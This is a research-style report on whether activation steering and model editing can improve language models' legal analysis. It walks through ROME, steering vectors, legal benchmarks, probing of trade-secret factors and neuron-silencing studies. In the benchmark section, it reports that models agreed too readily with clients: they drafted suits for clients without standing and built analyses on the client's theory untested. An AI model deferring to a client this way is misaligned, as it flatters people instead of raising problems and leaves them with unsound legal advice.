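# Limits of activation steering and model editing for complex domain reasoning such as legal analysis

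## What are steering and editing, and what does legal analysis require?

Activation steering and model editing change how a large language model behaves without retraining the whole model. Steering alters the numbers a model computes while it processes text, but leaves its stored weights unchanged. Editing rewrites a small part of those weights, most often to replace one fact with another. Both grew out of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and both need very little computation compared with ordinary training.

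The best-known results in steering and editing concern single traits or facts, such as how readily a model refuses a request or which city it names as the home of a landmark. In legal analysis, a lawyer has to settle a chain of questions, each of which depends on earlier answers and on the details of one dispute. Whether such small interventions can produce this kind of reasoning, or whether a model needs further training first, depends on what the techniques change and what legal analysis involves. The founding experiments used general text and everyday facts, so any conclusions about law drawn from them are inferences.

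### What passes through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The list at a given layer and token position is an activation.

No layer replaces the list. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, which is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The name for this running activation is the residual stream. A layer makes two additions to it:

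h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the activation at "it" can include information from "the agreement" ten words earlier. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the activation at each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

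A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Prompting changes the input, and therefore the activations, but not the weights. In fine-tuning, a developer supplies examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model gives those examples higher probability. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-eight LoRA addition to it is the product of two thin matrices that together hold about 65,000.

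Reinforcement learning and distillation also change weights. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote. Developers use both to turn a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

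*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares a model's computation to a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path partway across.

### Steering: adding a direction

The usual recipe needs two sets of examples that differ in one respect. Suppose, to invent a legal case, that someone wants a model to take the opposing side's arguments seriously. They collect passages that answer the other side and matched passages that ignore it, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer. Then they average each set and subtract the second average from the first. Subject matter, length and whatever else the two sets share should mostly cancel, and the contrast remains as a steering vector, v. When the model later works on new text, they add a scaled copy of v at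 the chosen layer:

h becomes h + αv

Here h is the activation and α a single number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

The arithmetic is simple, but the steering strength, the layers and the contrasting examples need careful choice. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, note that the output can become incoherent if α is too large and may not change if it is too small. They searched by hand for the strength and the layers. To build a refusal vector, they combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They then used the main axis of difference between the two groups as the vector, instead of simply subtracting one group from the other.

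Steering assumes that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that adding more of a direction adds more of the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Under this assumption, v is only as good as the contrast used to compute it. Passages that answer the other side's arguments use "however" and "even if" a lot, so a vector computed from them could just make the model write "however" more often.

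Two variants of steering matter for law. In conditional steering, a developer uses a second vector to detect a chosen kind of input from the model's activations, and steers the model only when the activations match. Lee and colleagues, for example, implemented a rule to refuse anything that is not about legal advice. In trained steering, a developer starts with an arbitrary v and optimises it until the model's outputs score better, keeping all the original weights frozen. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, and they emphasise this distinction between vectors that researchers derive from example inputs and vectors that they optimise for desired outputs.

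### Editing: rewriting one association

Model editing starts with finding where a model's weights store a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Space Needle*, *is located in* and *Seattle*. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, so that the model completes the sentence with "Paris".

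To find where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran the same sentence through the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run, at one layer and one position, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs carried most of the effect at that position, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLPs work rather like a lookup table that takes in the subject and returns what the model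 has stored about it.

The edit changes one matrix, W, in one such layer. W turns a key, the pattern that stands for the subject, into a value, the pattern that carries its stored properties. ROME obtains the key k by averaging over a small set of texts that end in the subject's name, each with a short random opening. It finds the new value u by optimisation, searching for a pattern that makes the model answer "Paris" while disturbing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Then:

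W becomes W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C summarises the keys the layer receives for ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Λ is a scaled copy of u − Wk, the difference between the value the editor wants and the layer's current output. The new matrix multiplied by k gives exactly u, and the formula disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible. The addition is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA.

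On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME raised the rate at which GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. This result is strong but narrow, since it covers the completion of a sentence about one subject. An edited model may still fail to apply the new fact in its other answers. Barez and colleagues also report that early editors, including ROME, substantially damaged models' general abilities, a problem that newer methods have largely reduced.

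### What a legal analysis consists of

Law schools widely teach legal analysis as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Most of the work is in the application. After finding the rule that governs the dispute, a lawyer decides which facts matter under it, interprets its vague terms, compares the case with decided ones, and answers the other side's arguments before reaching a conclusion. In practice the order is looser, since a precedent found late can change which facts matter.

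US trade-secret law is a good example because researchers in AI and law have analysed it in detail. Their main tool is the legal factor, a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. CATO, a program that builds arguments from precedents, uses 26 factors, thirteen for each party. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists them all. Each factor has a rationale. For example, a plaintiff who reveals its information during negotiations has a weaker case because, according to *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), it gave its property away.

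In a hypothetical dispute with few facts, a supplier signs a nondisclosure agreement with a manufacturer and later sells a rival product that uses the manufacturer's process. The manufacturer had restricted access to the files describing the process. Anyone who bought the manufacturer's product could have taken it apart to work out the process, but the supplier did not do so.

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) sets out a two-part version of the governing rule, drawn from CATO. First, the information must be a trade secret, meaning it was valuable and its owner kept it adequately secret. Second, the defendant must have misappropriated it, either by using it in breach of confidence or by getting it through improper means. The defendant bears the burden of proof on the first part and the plaintiff on the second.

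Three of the facts match factors. The agreement (F4) and the access controls (F6) favour the manufacturer. The fact that others could reverse-engineer the product (F16) favours the supplier. A separate factor, F25, covers a defendant who actually reverse-engineered the product, and it does not apply here. Its absence does not count in the manufacturer's favour, since Bench-Capon observes that a missing factor is in general no reason to find for the other party. But without F25, the supplier lacks what might have been its best defence. In *Kinnear-Weed v. Humble Oil*, as Bench-Capon codes the case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential, yet the defendant won, having reverse-engineered it.

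The next difficulty is interpreting vague terms. The access controls might not amount to adequate protection if, for example, the whole building knows the password. CATO allows for this, since a plaintiff can do enough to avoid the factor for having no security measures (F19) but too little to earn F6. Similarly, the agreement's wording may not cover this process. The plaintiff in *MBL v. Diekman* had both a nondisclosure agreement and security measures but lost, and one factor against it was that the agreement did not specify what was confidential.

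The manufacturer would probably cite *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 Alabama decision about the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, as precedent. Mason had guarded his recipe and won, although others could easily duplicate it. The court did not require absolute secrecy, and it weighed ease of duplication along with the other evidence.

The supplier can answer in two ways. It can distinguish *Mason*, where the product was unique (F15), and argue that security measures alone do not outweigh the ease of reverse engineering. Or it can cite a counterexample. *Sandlin v. Johnson* also combined security measures with information open to reverse engineering, and there the defendant won. The manufacturer has a reply to each. The *Mason* court's passage on duplication makes no mention of uniqueness, so Bench-Capon reads the decision as ranking F6 above F16 without help from F15. And the plaintiff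 in *Sandlin* had disclosed its information to outsiders, and to the defendant during negotiations, whereas a signed agreement bound the supplier here. (The coding of these cases into factors is Bench-Capon's own, and he warns against relying on it in court.)

The manufacturer should probably win because the process still counts as a secret, even though others could have discovered it, and the supplier broke the agreement by using it. A careful lawyer would add that this conclusion is only as certain as the answers about the access controls and the contract's wording.

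Steering and editing fit these steps unevenly. An edit suits a rule that can be written as a triple, such as "claims of this kind expire after three years," but not a standard such as "adequately secret," which has no object to swap. A steering vector suits a general habit, such as remembering to answer the other side, but that habit doesn't supply the fact that the plaintiff in *Sandlin* had talked to outsiders. This argument rests on the form of the methods, not on legal experiments. The model may also already know *Sandlin* and be able to make the comparison, in which case steering would not need to supply the fact.

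### Eliciting an ability or installing one

A steering vector is a few thousand numbers, which cannot hold much law. If one made a model reason like a trade-secret lawyer, the model must already have had the knowledge and most of the skill. Bringing these out is called elicitation, as distinct from installing an ability, which means enabling the model to do something it could not do before.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) try to make the distinction usable. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. An intervention elicits a capability if it makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and creates, or installs, a capability if it enlarges the set. The qualifier "practically" matters because a language model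 gives some tiny probability to almost any string of words, including a flawless legal brief, so the mere possibility of an output is not evidence of ability.

A little arithmetic shows how easily the two get confused. Reinforcement learning on language models usually carries a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the original model. For two candidate answers a and b, with rewards R(a) and R(b), the ideal result of such training is:

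log odds of a over b after training = log odds before + (R(a) − R(b)) / β

Suppose a base model writes the right analysis of the supplier's case once for every hundred times it writes a tempting wrong one. The log odds of the right answer start at about −4.6. If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, the right answer becomes more common once β drops below roughly 0.22. Training has then only raised the probability of an answer the model could already write, although accuracy rises sharply and the model seems to have learned trade-secret law. Training could not have rewarded the right analysis if the model had never produced it.

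So the name of a training method does not show which of the two occurred. Fine-tuning on examples may only make something the model already does more reliable, while distillation can transfer reasoning that the smaller model would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning can do either, and Li and Liu argue that the answer depends on whether search, tools or new information widened what the model could reach. Their paper offers no experiments, and they concede that accessible support has no single agreed measure. The natural check is to sample many answers from the model as it was before training and look for a good one. In law, someone has to read the reasoning in those answers, because "the plaintiff wins" is right half the time by luck.

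The claim that models could reach expert reasoning "without advances in training" is ambiguous because some steering vectors are themselves trained. Computing a vector by subtracting one average activation from another involves no training by any definition. But Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained their vectors in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, and Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train theirs in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. Both teams left the model's original weights unchanged, but they still needed practice problems, a score and an optimiser, as in ordinary training.

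Steering and editing overlap in other ways too. Adding the same αv at every position has the same effect as adding αv to one of a layer's bias terms, so a developer can store a fixed steering vector as an edit to the weights. ROME uses an optimiser to find its new value. Wehner and colleagues describe using an honesty vector to guide the training of a LoRA. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that apply the vector during training to redirect what the model learns, and the corrected behaviour ends up in the weights.

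Steering and editing methods differ in whether they change the model's weights and whether they need a new training signal. The second difference matters more for legal work. If training a steering vector required thousands of legal problems with reliable scores, collecting them would still be the hardest part, however few numbers the training adjusted.

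## How well do language models already do legal analysis?

As of late 2026, the strongest models earn top grades on law school exams, and in one test of legal research, AI products answered more accurately than lawyers. But on realistic law-firm assignments, the best model meets every requirement only about a quarter of the time. A steering vector or an edit would have to improve on these scores to be useful. These results come from legal tasks, but the models were trained, prompted and given tools in the usual way, without steering or editing.

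### Exams and short questions

Language models do well on LegalBench, a large collection of short legal reasoning tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best accuracy rose from roughly 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026.

Law exams are harder. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams from the University of Zurich, mostly on Swiss, European and international law. Three language models grade each open answer against the professor's own, and the lowest mark counts. In a check on 50 answers, this panel's marks were usually closer to the average of two legal experts' marks than a third expert's were. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did best on the open questions, with 70.2 out of 100, though current models may well do better.

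A model's score on the multiple-choice questions can depend heavily on the number of options. Each question lists several legal statements, and the options are different combinations of true and false. On a set of questions with five statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 68.6% of the time from four options, but only 35.6% of the time from 32. Five true-or-false statements have 32 possible combinations, so with 32 options the model has to judge all five correctly and can't use the list of options to narrow down the answer. If its errors were independent, 35.6% would mean that it judged about 81% of single statements correctly. On the 16-option version, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 52.5%, among the tested models, which date from early 2026 or before.

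Law professors at the University of Maryland have graded models on the same curve as their students. GPT-5.5 took eight finals in spring 2026 and earned grades from B+ to A+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). OpenAI's o3 had earned B to A+ a year earlier, and the professors saw no clear improvement. They accept that this could be noise in a small sample. A curve also measures progress poorly near the top, since a model that already gets an A+ can't get a higher grade.

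### Whole assignments

Exam questions come with the facts already selected. Harvey, which builds AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark of longer assignments for agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps). In one public example, the agent has to search the contracts in an acquisition for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, then write a report for the deal team.

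Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses 120 unpublished tasks from this benchmark. The agent can read and edit files but has no internet access. Two models grade its work, and it passes a task only if the work meets every criterion. On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, passing 27.1% of tasks although it met 96.3% of the individual criteria.

Small errors add up quickly under this rule. An agent that met each of 35 criteria with an independent probability of 0.963 would meet all of them 27% of the time. Grading errors also add up. A grader that wrongly failed one criterion in a hundred would reject a perfect 35-criterion report about 30% of the time. So the pass rate probably understates how often the work would be useful to a lawyer. But a missed clause can be expensive, and a lawyer who doesn't know which clause is missing has to check all the contracts again.

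Scores on legal benchmarks are rising fast. Zhang, Esposito and Yang report that the best pass rate on Harvey's benchmark went from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. (Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy, so the November figure isn't strictly comparable.) Another strict test, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, requires an answer to contain every element listed by legal experts, an average of nine per question. The best score was 48% in July and is now 55.8%, achieved by Gemini 4 Carbon. On LegalReasonBench, which tests longer matters, the best model earned 51% of the available credit and none completed a matter in full. The company micro1 makes LegalReasonBench and employs Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who say the independent benchmarks alone support the same conclusion.

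These leaderboards rank only models, so they don't show how many tasks a good lawyer would pass under the same rule. The nearest comparison, from October 2025, is older and covers only legal research. In it, Vals AI found that both legal and general AI products were more accurate than lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex, which run the three largest AI legal research platforms, did not take part.

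### The errors that remain

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the parts of a legal analysis separately. Its 850 questions come from Chinese legal practice, and legal experts wrote about 12,500 criteria for grading the answers. A model grades the answers, and its marks correlated well with those of human experts. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score in January 2026, at 69.7%. On the case-analysis questions it earned 88% of the marks for stating the facts, but 60% for reasoning and 49% for citing the right statutes. Most models also lost marks when they had to take the steps of an argument in a fixed order.

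Some of the statute errors involved repealed or outdated law, which Shi and colleagues attribute to old training text. Common-law systems have a similar problem with overruled precedents. o3's lowest grade at Maryland was in administrative law, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a leading precedent on deference to government agencies, after the model's training data ended. A 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Savelka and Ashley tests whether models can identify which US Supreme Court decisions overruled earlier ones. A model whose training data lacks the newer decision needs that information from a document, further training or an edit.

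Other errors come from agreeing too readily with the client. When Shi and colleagues had models draft court documents, some followed instructions to sue for a client who had no standing (the legal right to bring the case), whereas a lawyer would have raised the problem first.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle clients in conversation. Legal experts rewrote 461 Chinese and US court cases as stories that a client might tell, including claims that the court had rejected. The model could question a simulated client for up to ten turns before writing a memo, which a panel of models then compared with the court's findings. GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models in June 2026. Its memos covered 84% of the relevant facts but resolved only 54% of the legal issues. Models often built their analysis on the client's theory without testing it. In the trade-secret dispute,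 a model that did this would accept the manufacturer's word that the process was secret without asking how many people knew the password.

Models also did worse when the simulated clients deferred to them or volunteered little information, though such clients most need a lawyer to take the lead.

Hallucination is a separate problem from omission. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, meaning an error that the supplied documents don't support and that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The newest models still differ greatly in how often they make such errors. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any model in the top fifteen, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and its final score was 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, met slightly fewer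 criteria but averaged only 0.06 hallucinations and scored 15.0%. The hallucination counts include any unsupported statement of substance, so they aren't rates of invented case citations. Fan and colleagues did find that references to fictitious authorities were a recurring error in exam answers.

### Training, size, reasoning and documents

No experiment has cleanly separated the causes of a model's legal ability, but comparisons between related models give a rough picture. Size matters a great deal within one family. On LEXam's open questions, Llama 3.1 scored 10.0 with 8 billion parameters and 43.1 with 405 billion. Training can make up for much of that difference. Gemma 3 scored 41.3 with 12 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues suggest that its multilingual training may have helped because many of the questions are in German.

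Longer reasoning has less consistent effects. DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning mode raised its score by only half a point on LEXam's open questions but by about five points on PLawBench. However, Qwen models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters scored more than five points lower on PLawBench in the versions trained for long reasoning than in the ordinary versions. The benefit looks larger on agent tasks, at least for a strong model. GPT-6.2 Astra's score in Artificial Analysis' test rose from 8.1% at medium effort to 15.0% at maximum. A steering vector that only made a small model reason longer might therefore do little to improve its legal analysis, or even make it worse.

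A retrieval system searches a collection of legal sources and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Schwarcz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial in which law students completed six tasks using a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, the reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview (preprint figures).

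Students using Vincent produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but added hallucinations, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). This is consistent with the idea that giving a model documents prevents hallucinations and that reasoning improves the argument, but the trial can't establish this because the two products also differ in other ways.

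The trial does show how much the tools had improved. In an earlier one, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Trials like these measure a person and a model together, and the combination can be worse than the person alone. Stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI, according to a summary of Schwarcz's research in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

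A closer comparison uses one underlying model. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a legal product that combines GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for professional legal work. In Artificial Analysis' test of 120 tasks, version 6.2 of that product scored 20.8%, against 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference of about seven passes. If OpenAI's description is complete, the gain needed no further training of the model, which makes the product a strong baseline for steering to beat. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the tools.

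Retrieved cases can also help with interpreting vague terms. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested on 16 vague concepts from Chinese law, such as whether "dwelling" in the law of theft includes a tent or a school dormitory. The system finds judgments that use the term and extracts the courts' reasons for applying it or not. It then balances the two kinds of case, because the term applied in more than ten times as many judgments as it didn't. A model summarises the reasons into an interpretation, with examples of both kinds.

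Human evaluators rated the model's interpretations comparable to those written by legal experts, and more comprehensive, though slightly less accurate. The model was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model far weaker than the best ones of 2026. It used about 165 relevant cases per concept, which supplied much of what a lawyer would otherwise know from experience. A similar collection of trade-secret decisions might help a model judge whether the manufacturer's process was "adequately secret", although Luo and colleagues did not test US law.

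### Why results on small models may not carry over

Steering and editing both need access to a model's internals, so researchers outside the large AI companies work on open models, and nearly all choose small ones because they are cheap to run. The gap between those and the best legal performers is wide:

| Test | Best score | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| LEXam, open questions (out of 100) | GPT-5: 70.2 | Qwen2.5 7B: 16.7; Llama 3.1 8B: 10.0 |
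| PLawBench, overall (%) | GPT-5.2: 69.7 | Qwen 4B: 50.5; Qwen 8B: 43.1 |
| DLawBench, legal reasoning (0 to 1) | GPT-5.5: 0.562 | LegalOne 8B: 0.076 |

Small models look better on PLawBench, and its separate marks for facts, reasoning and statutes help explain why. On case analysis, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 90% of the marks for stating the facts, slightly more than GPT-5.2. But it earned only 45% for reasoning and 24% for statutes, compared with 60% and 49% for GPT-5.2. The small model can restate a case about as well as GPT-5.2 but has learned much less of the law that governs it, so missing knowledge would limit steering sooner in the small model.

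Results from steering a small model could overstate or understate what steering would do for a larger one. A vector might double Llama 3.1 8B's exam score by making it structure its answers, which GPT-5 already does. A vector might also fail on the small model because it hasn't learned the relevant cases, and succeed on a larger one that has learned them but doesn't always mention them. Specialising a small model in law doesn't easily solve this problem. LegalOne 8B, a legal model, came last of the 26 models in DLawBench, and the consultations supported only 27% of the claims in its memos.

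Some open models are much stronger. Zhang, Shi and colleagues scored Kimi K2.6 at 0.424 for legal reasoning, three times the score of the better of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. On the law-firm tasks, Vals AI recorded a pass rate of 10.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, and 5.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers could steer or edit these larger open models without a company's permission, but they would need far more computing power than for an 8-billion-parameter model.

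## What legal concepts have been found inside language models?

Researchers have to find a legal concept inside a model before they can steer or edit it. They have read all 26 of CATO's trade-secret factors from the activations of three small models, and found neurons whose removal sharply lowers a model's scores on legal tests. Nobody appears to have found a component they can change to make a model better at legal analysis.

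The evidence comes in three grades. A concept is readable if a classifier can detect it from the model's activations. A component is necessary if silencing it makes the model do worse. An ability is improvable if changing some component makes the model do the task better, and only this would make steering a route to expert analysis. Because a readable concept may play no part in the model's answer, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats interventions as one of the most direct ways to check whether a feature helps cause a behaviour or only accompanies it. The reading and silencing experiments below used legal material, while the main steering experiment used moral questions.

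### Reading trade-secret factors

Real trade-secret cases usually contain several factors at once, so it is hard to tell which one a classifier has detected. Zhang and Ashley therefore had a language model write short passages that each express one factor and any others it implies. In one passage for the factor "no security measures" (F19), a biotech company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Two other models checked the labels, and human readers agreed with 217 of the 220 labels they examined. The collection has 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any.

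Zhang and Ashley ran these passages through the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. At three depths in each model, they averaged the activations over each passage and trained a separate probe for each factor. The best probe for each factor scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on passages left out of training.

The score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the probe ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

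They also tested how much of this information single features contain, using public sparse autoencoders that split each activation into tens of thousands of features. For each factor, they picked the feature that best separated the training passages. These features scored between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor and the model. At the middle layer they averaged about 0.95, and the best five features together averaged about 0.99. Five features picked at random scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

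When a factor is rare, a search using a feature with an AUC of 0.95 can easily return more wrong passages than right ones. Each factor appears in about 135 of the 3,961 test passages. At that AUC, an average passage that has the factor ranks below about 190 (5%) of the passages that lack it. Zhang and Ashley recommend that later work also report how many hits are correct at a fixed cut-off.

### Legal concepts or familiar words?

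Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier on only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage, using nothing from inside the models. It did almost perfectly too. A probe may therefore have learned to detect phrases such as "shared drive" and "no access controls" instead of a failure to protect a secret. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their probes don't separate a factor from the wording that expresses it.

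This problem is not limited to law. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare it to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard statistics, the neuroscientists found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An untrained copy of Qwen3 would be a useful control for the factor experiment. If probes could also read the factors from that copy, their scores would reflect the input words rather than any legal knowledge the model had learned.

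Two of the factors concern reverse engineering. F16 applies when a product could be reverse-engineered, and F25 applies when the defendant actually did it. The supplier's trade-secret dispute involves F16 but not F25. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single feature for both factors, scoring above 0.95 on each.

This confusion barely lowers the AUC. Passages about a product that merely could be reverse-engineered make up less than 4% of those that a detector for actual reverse engineering has to reject. A feature that responded equally to both kinds of passage, and to nothing else, would still score about 0.98 at detecting actual reverse engineering. Amplifying such a feature so that the model takes into account that the manufacturer's process was open to discovery might also push it toward treating the supplier as having reverse-engineered the product. Zhang and Ashley ran no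 interventions, so this is a guess.

The other two models had a different best feature for each factor. In all three models, the probes that used full activations must have distinguished the two factors more than 90% of the time, or their scores would have fallen below 0.998. The activations therefore contain the distinction, though perhaps only as the difference between "could" and "did" in the text. Other related factors also share features. In Qwen3-8B and in Gemma-2 2B, a single feature was the best detector of both information available from public sources (F24) and disclosure in a public forum (F27).

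A better test would change the legal facts and keep the wording nearly the same. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures, or in which an access restriction has no legal significance. An example of such a restriction is a password that everyone in the building knows. A word-counting classifier would probably still label these passages as showing security measures, so a probe that did not would be detecting something closer to the legal concept.

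### Reading constitutional principles

A small informal experiment on US constitutional law tested whether language models' activations could be used to predict which principles drove a court's decision, a harder task than detecting a stated fact. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much the majority opinion in each of 49 landmark Supreme Court cases relied on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters were then given the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule. The experiment used regression to try to predict the five scores from the activation at the last token.

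The regression beat versions fitted to shuffled scores more than 99% of the time in every model trained to follow instructions except Qwen 2.5 32B. It did not reliably beat them in the base models.

That seems to conflict with Zhang and Ashley, who detected every factor in base models, but the two tasks differ. Zhang and Ashley's passages state the factor outright, and averaging over the whole passage preserves it. The constitutional experiment used only the point just before the model answered. An instruction-trained model has probably partly formed an answer by then, whereas a base model may not process the text as a question.

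The cases are also famous, so a model could have memorised that *Roe v. Wade* rested on privacy rather than inferring it from the facts. New disputes would be a fairer test of legal reasoning. The sample of 49 cases is also small, given that each activation contains thousands of numbers.

Readable concepts could still help explain why a model makes a mistake. Suppose a model's summary of the trade-secret dispute leaves out the manufacturer's access controls. Zhang and Ashley propose checking whether the detector for security measures also failed on the original text. If it did, the model may never have encoded the fact. If the detector worked, the information was available but the model didn't use it, a kind of failure that steering is more likely to correct. The check depends on the quality of the detector, and one that responds to the word "password" would show little about whether the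 model had encoded the password's legal importance.

### Silencing the neurons that matter most

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) switched off neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes on the way to its result. They studied seven open models with between about 4 and 20 billion parameters. Three of their seven tests were legal: the Swiss exams of LEXam, a Chinese collection called LexEval, and a LexGLUE task on the holdings of US cases. All the legal questions were multiple choice. The other tests covered school mathematics, medicine, translation and physical common sense.

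To rank the neurons, they estimated how much the probability of the correct answer depended on each one:

importance = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's value, P is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and ∂P/∂h is how fast P rises as h rises. If h is 2 and P rises by 0.01 for each unit of h, then setting the neuron to zero should lower P by about two percentage points. This is an approximation, since P doesn't change in a straight line, but it takes little enough computation to run for every neuron in a model. Onami and colleagues averaged this estimate over a set of training questions, then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero while the model answered new questions. This was 1,305 neurons in GPT-OSS-20B and 9,338 in Gemma-3-12B.

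When Onami and colleagues silenced selected neurons in seven models, 20 of the 21 scores across three legal tests fell below 8%. Qwen3-14B's LexGLUE score dropped from 70.8% to 0.2%, but it was 71.0% when they silenced the same number of random neurons instead.

A model that had lost all its knowledge could still get about half the questions right on PIQA, the common-sense test, by guessing between the two answers offered. Three of the models scored zero on it after silencing, presumably because they had stopped giving answers that the scoring could recognise. The near-zero scores on the legal tests presumably have the same explanation, since guessing would score well above zero there too. The silenced neurons must therefore include some that the model needs to process a question or produce any answer, and the drop in scores cannot show how many of the others relate to law.

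A model may still have the knowledge after its accuracy falls. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The random control complicates the legal results further. Onami and colleagues describe performance after random silencing as almost identical to the original, but 12 of the 21 legal results moved by more than ten percentage points, ten of them upwards. Some of the oddest results are these:

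| Model and test | Original score (%) | Top 0.5% silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LEXam | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, LEXam | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LexEval | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIQA | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

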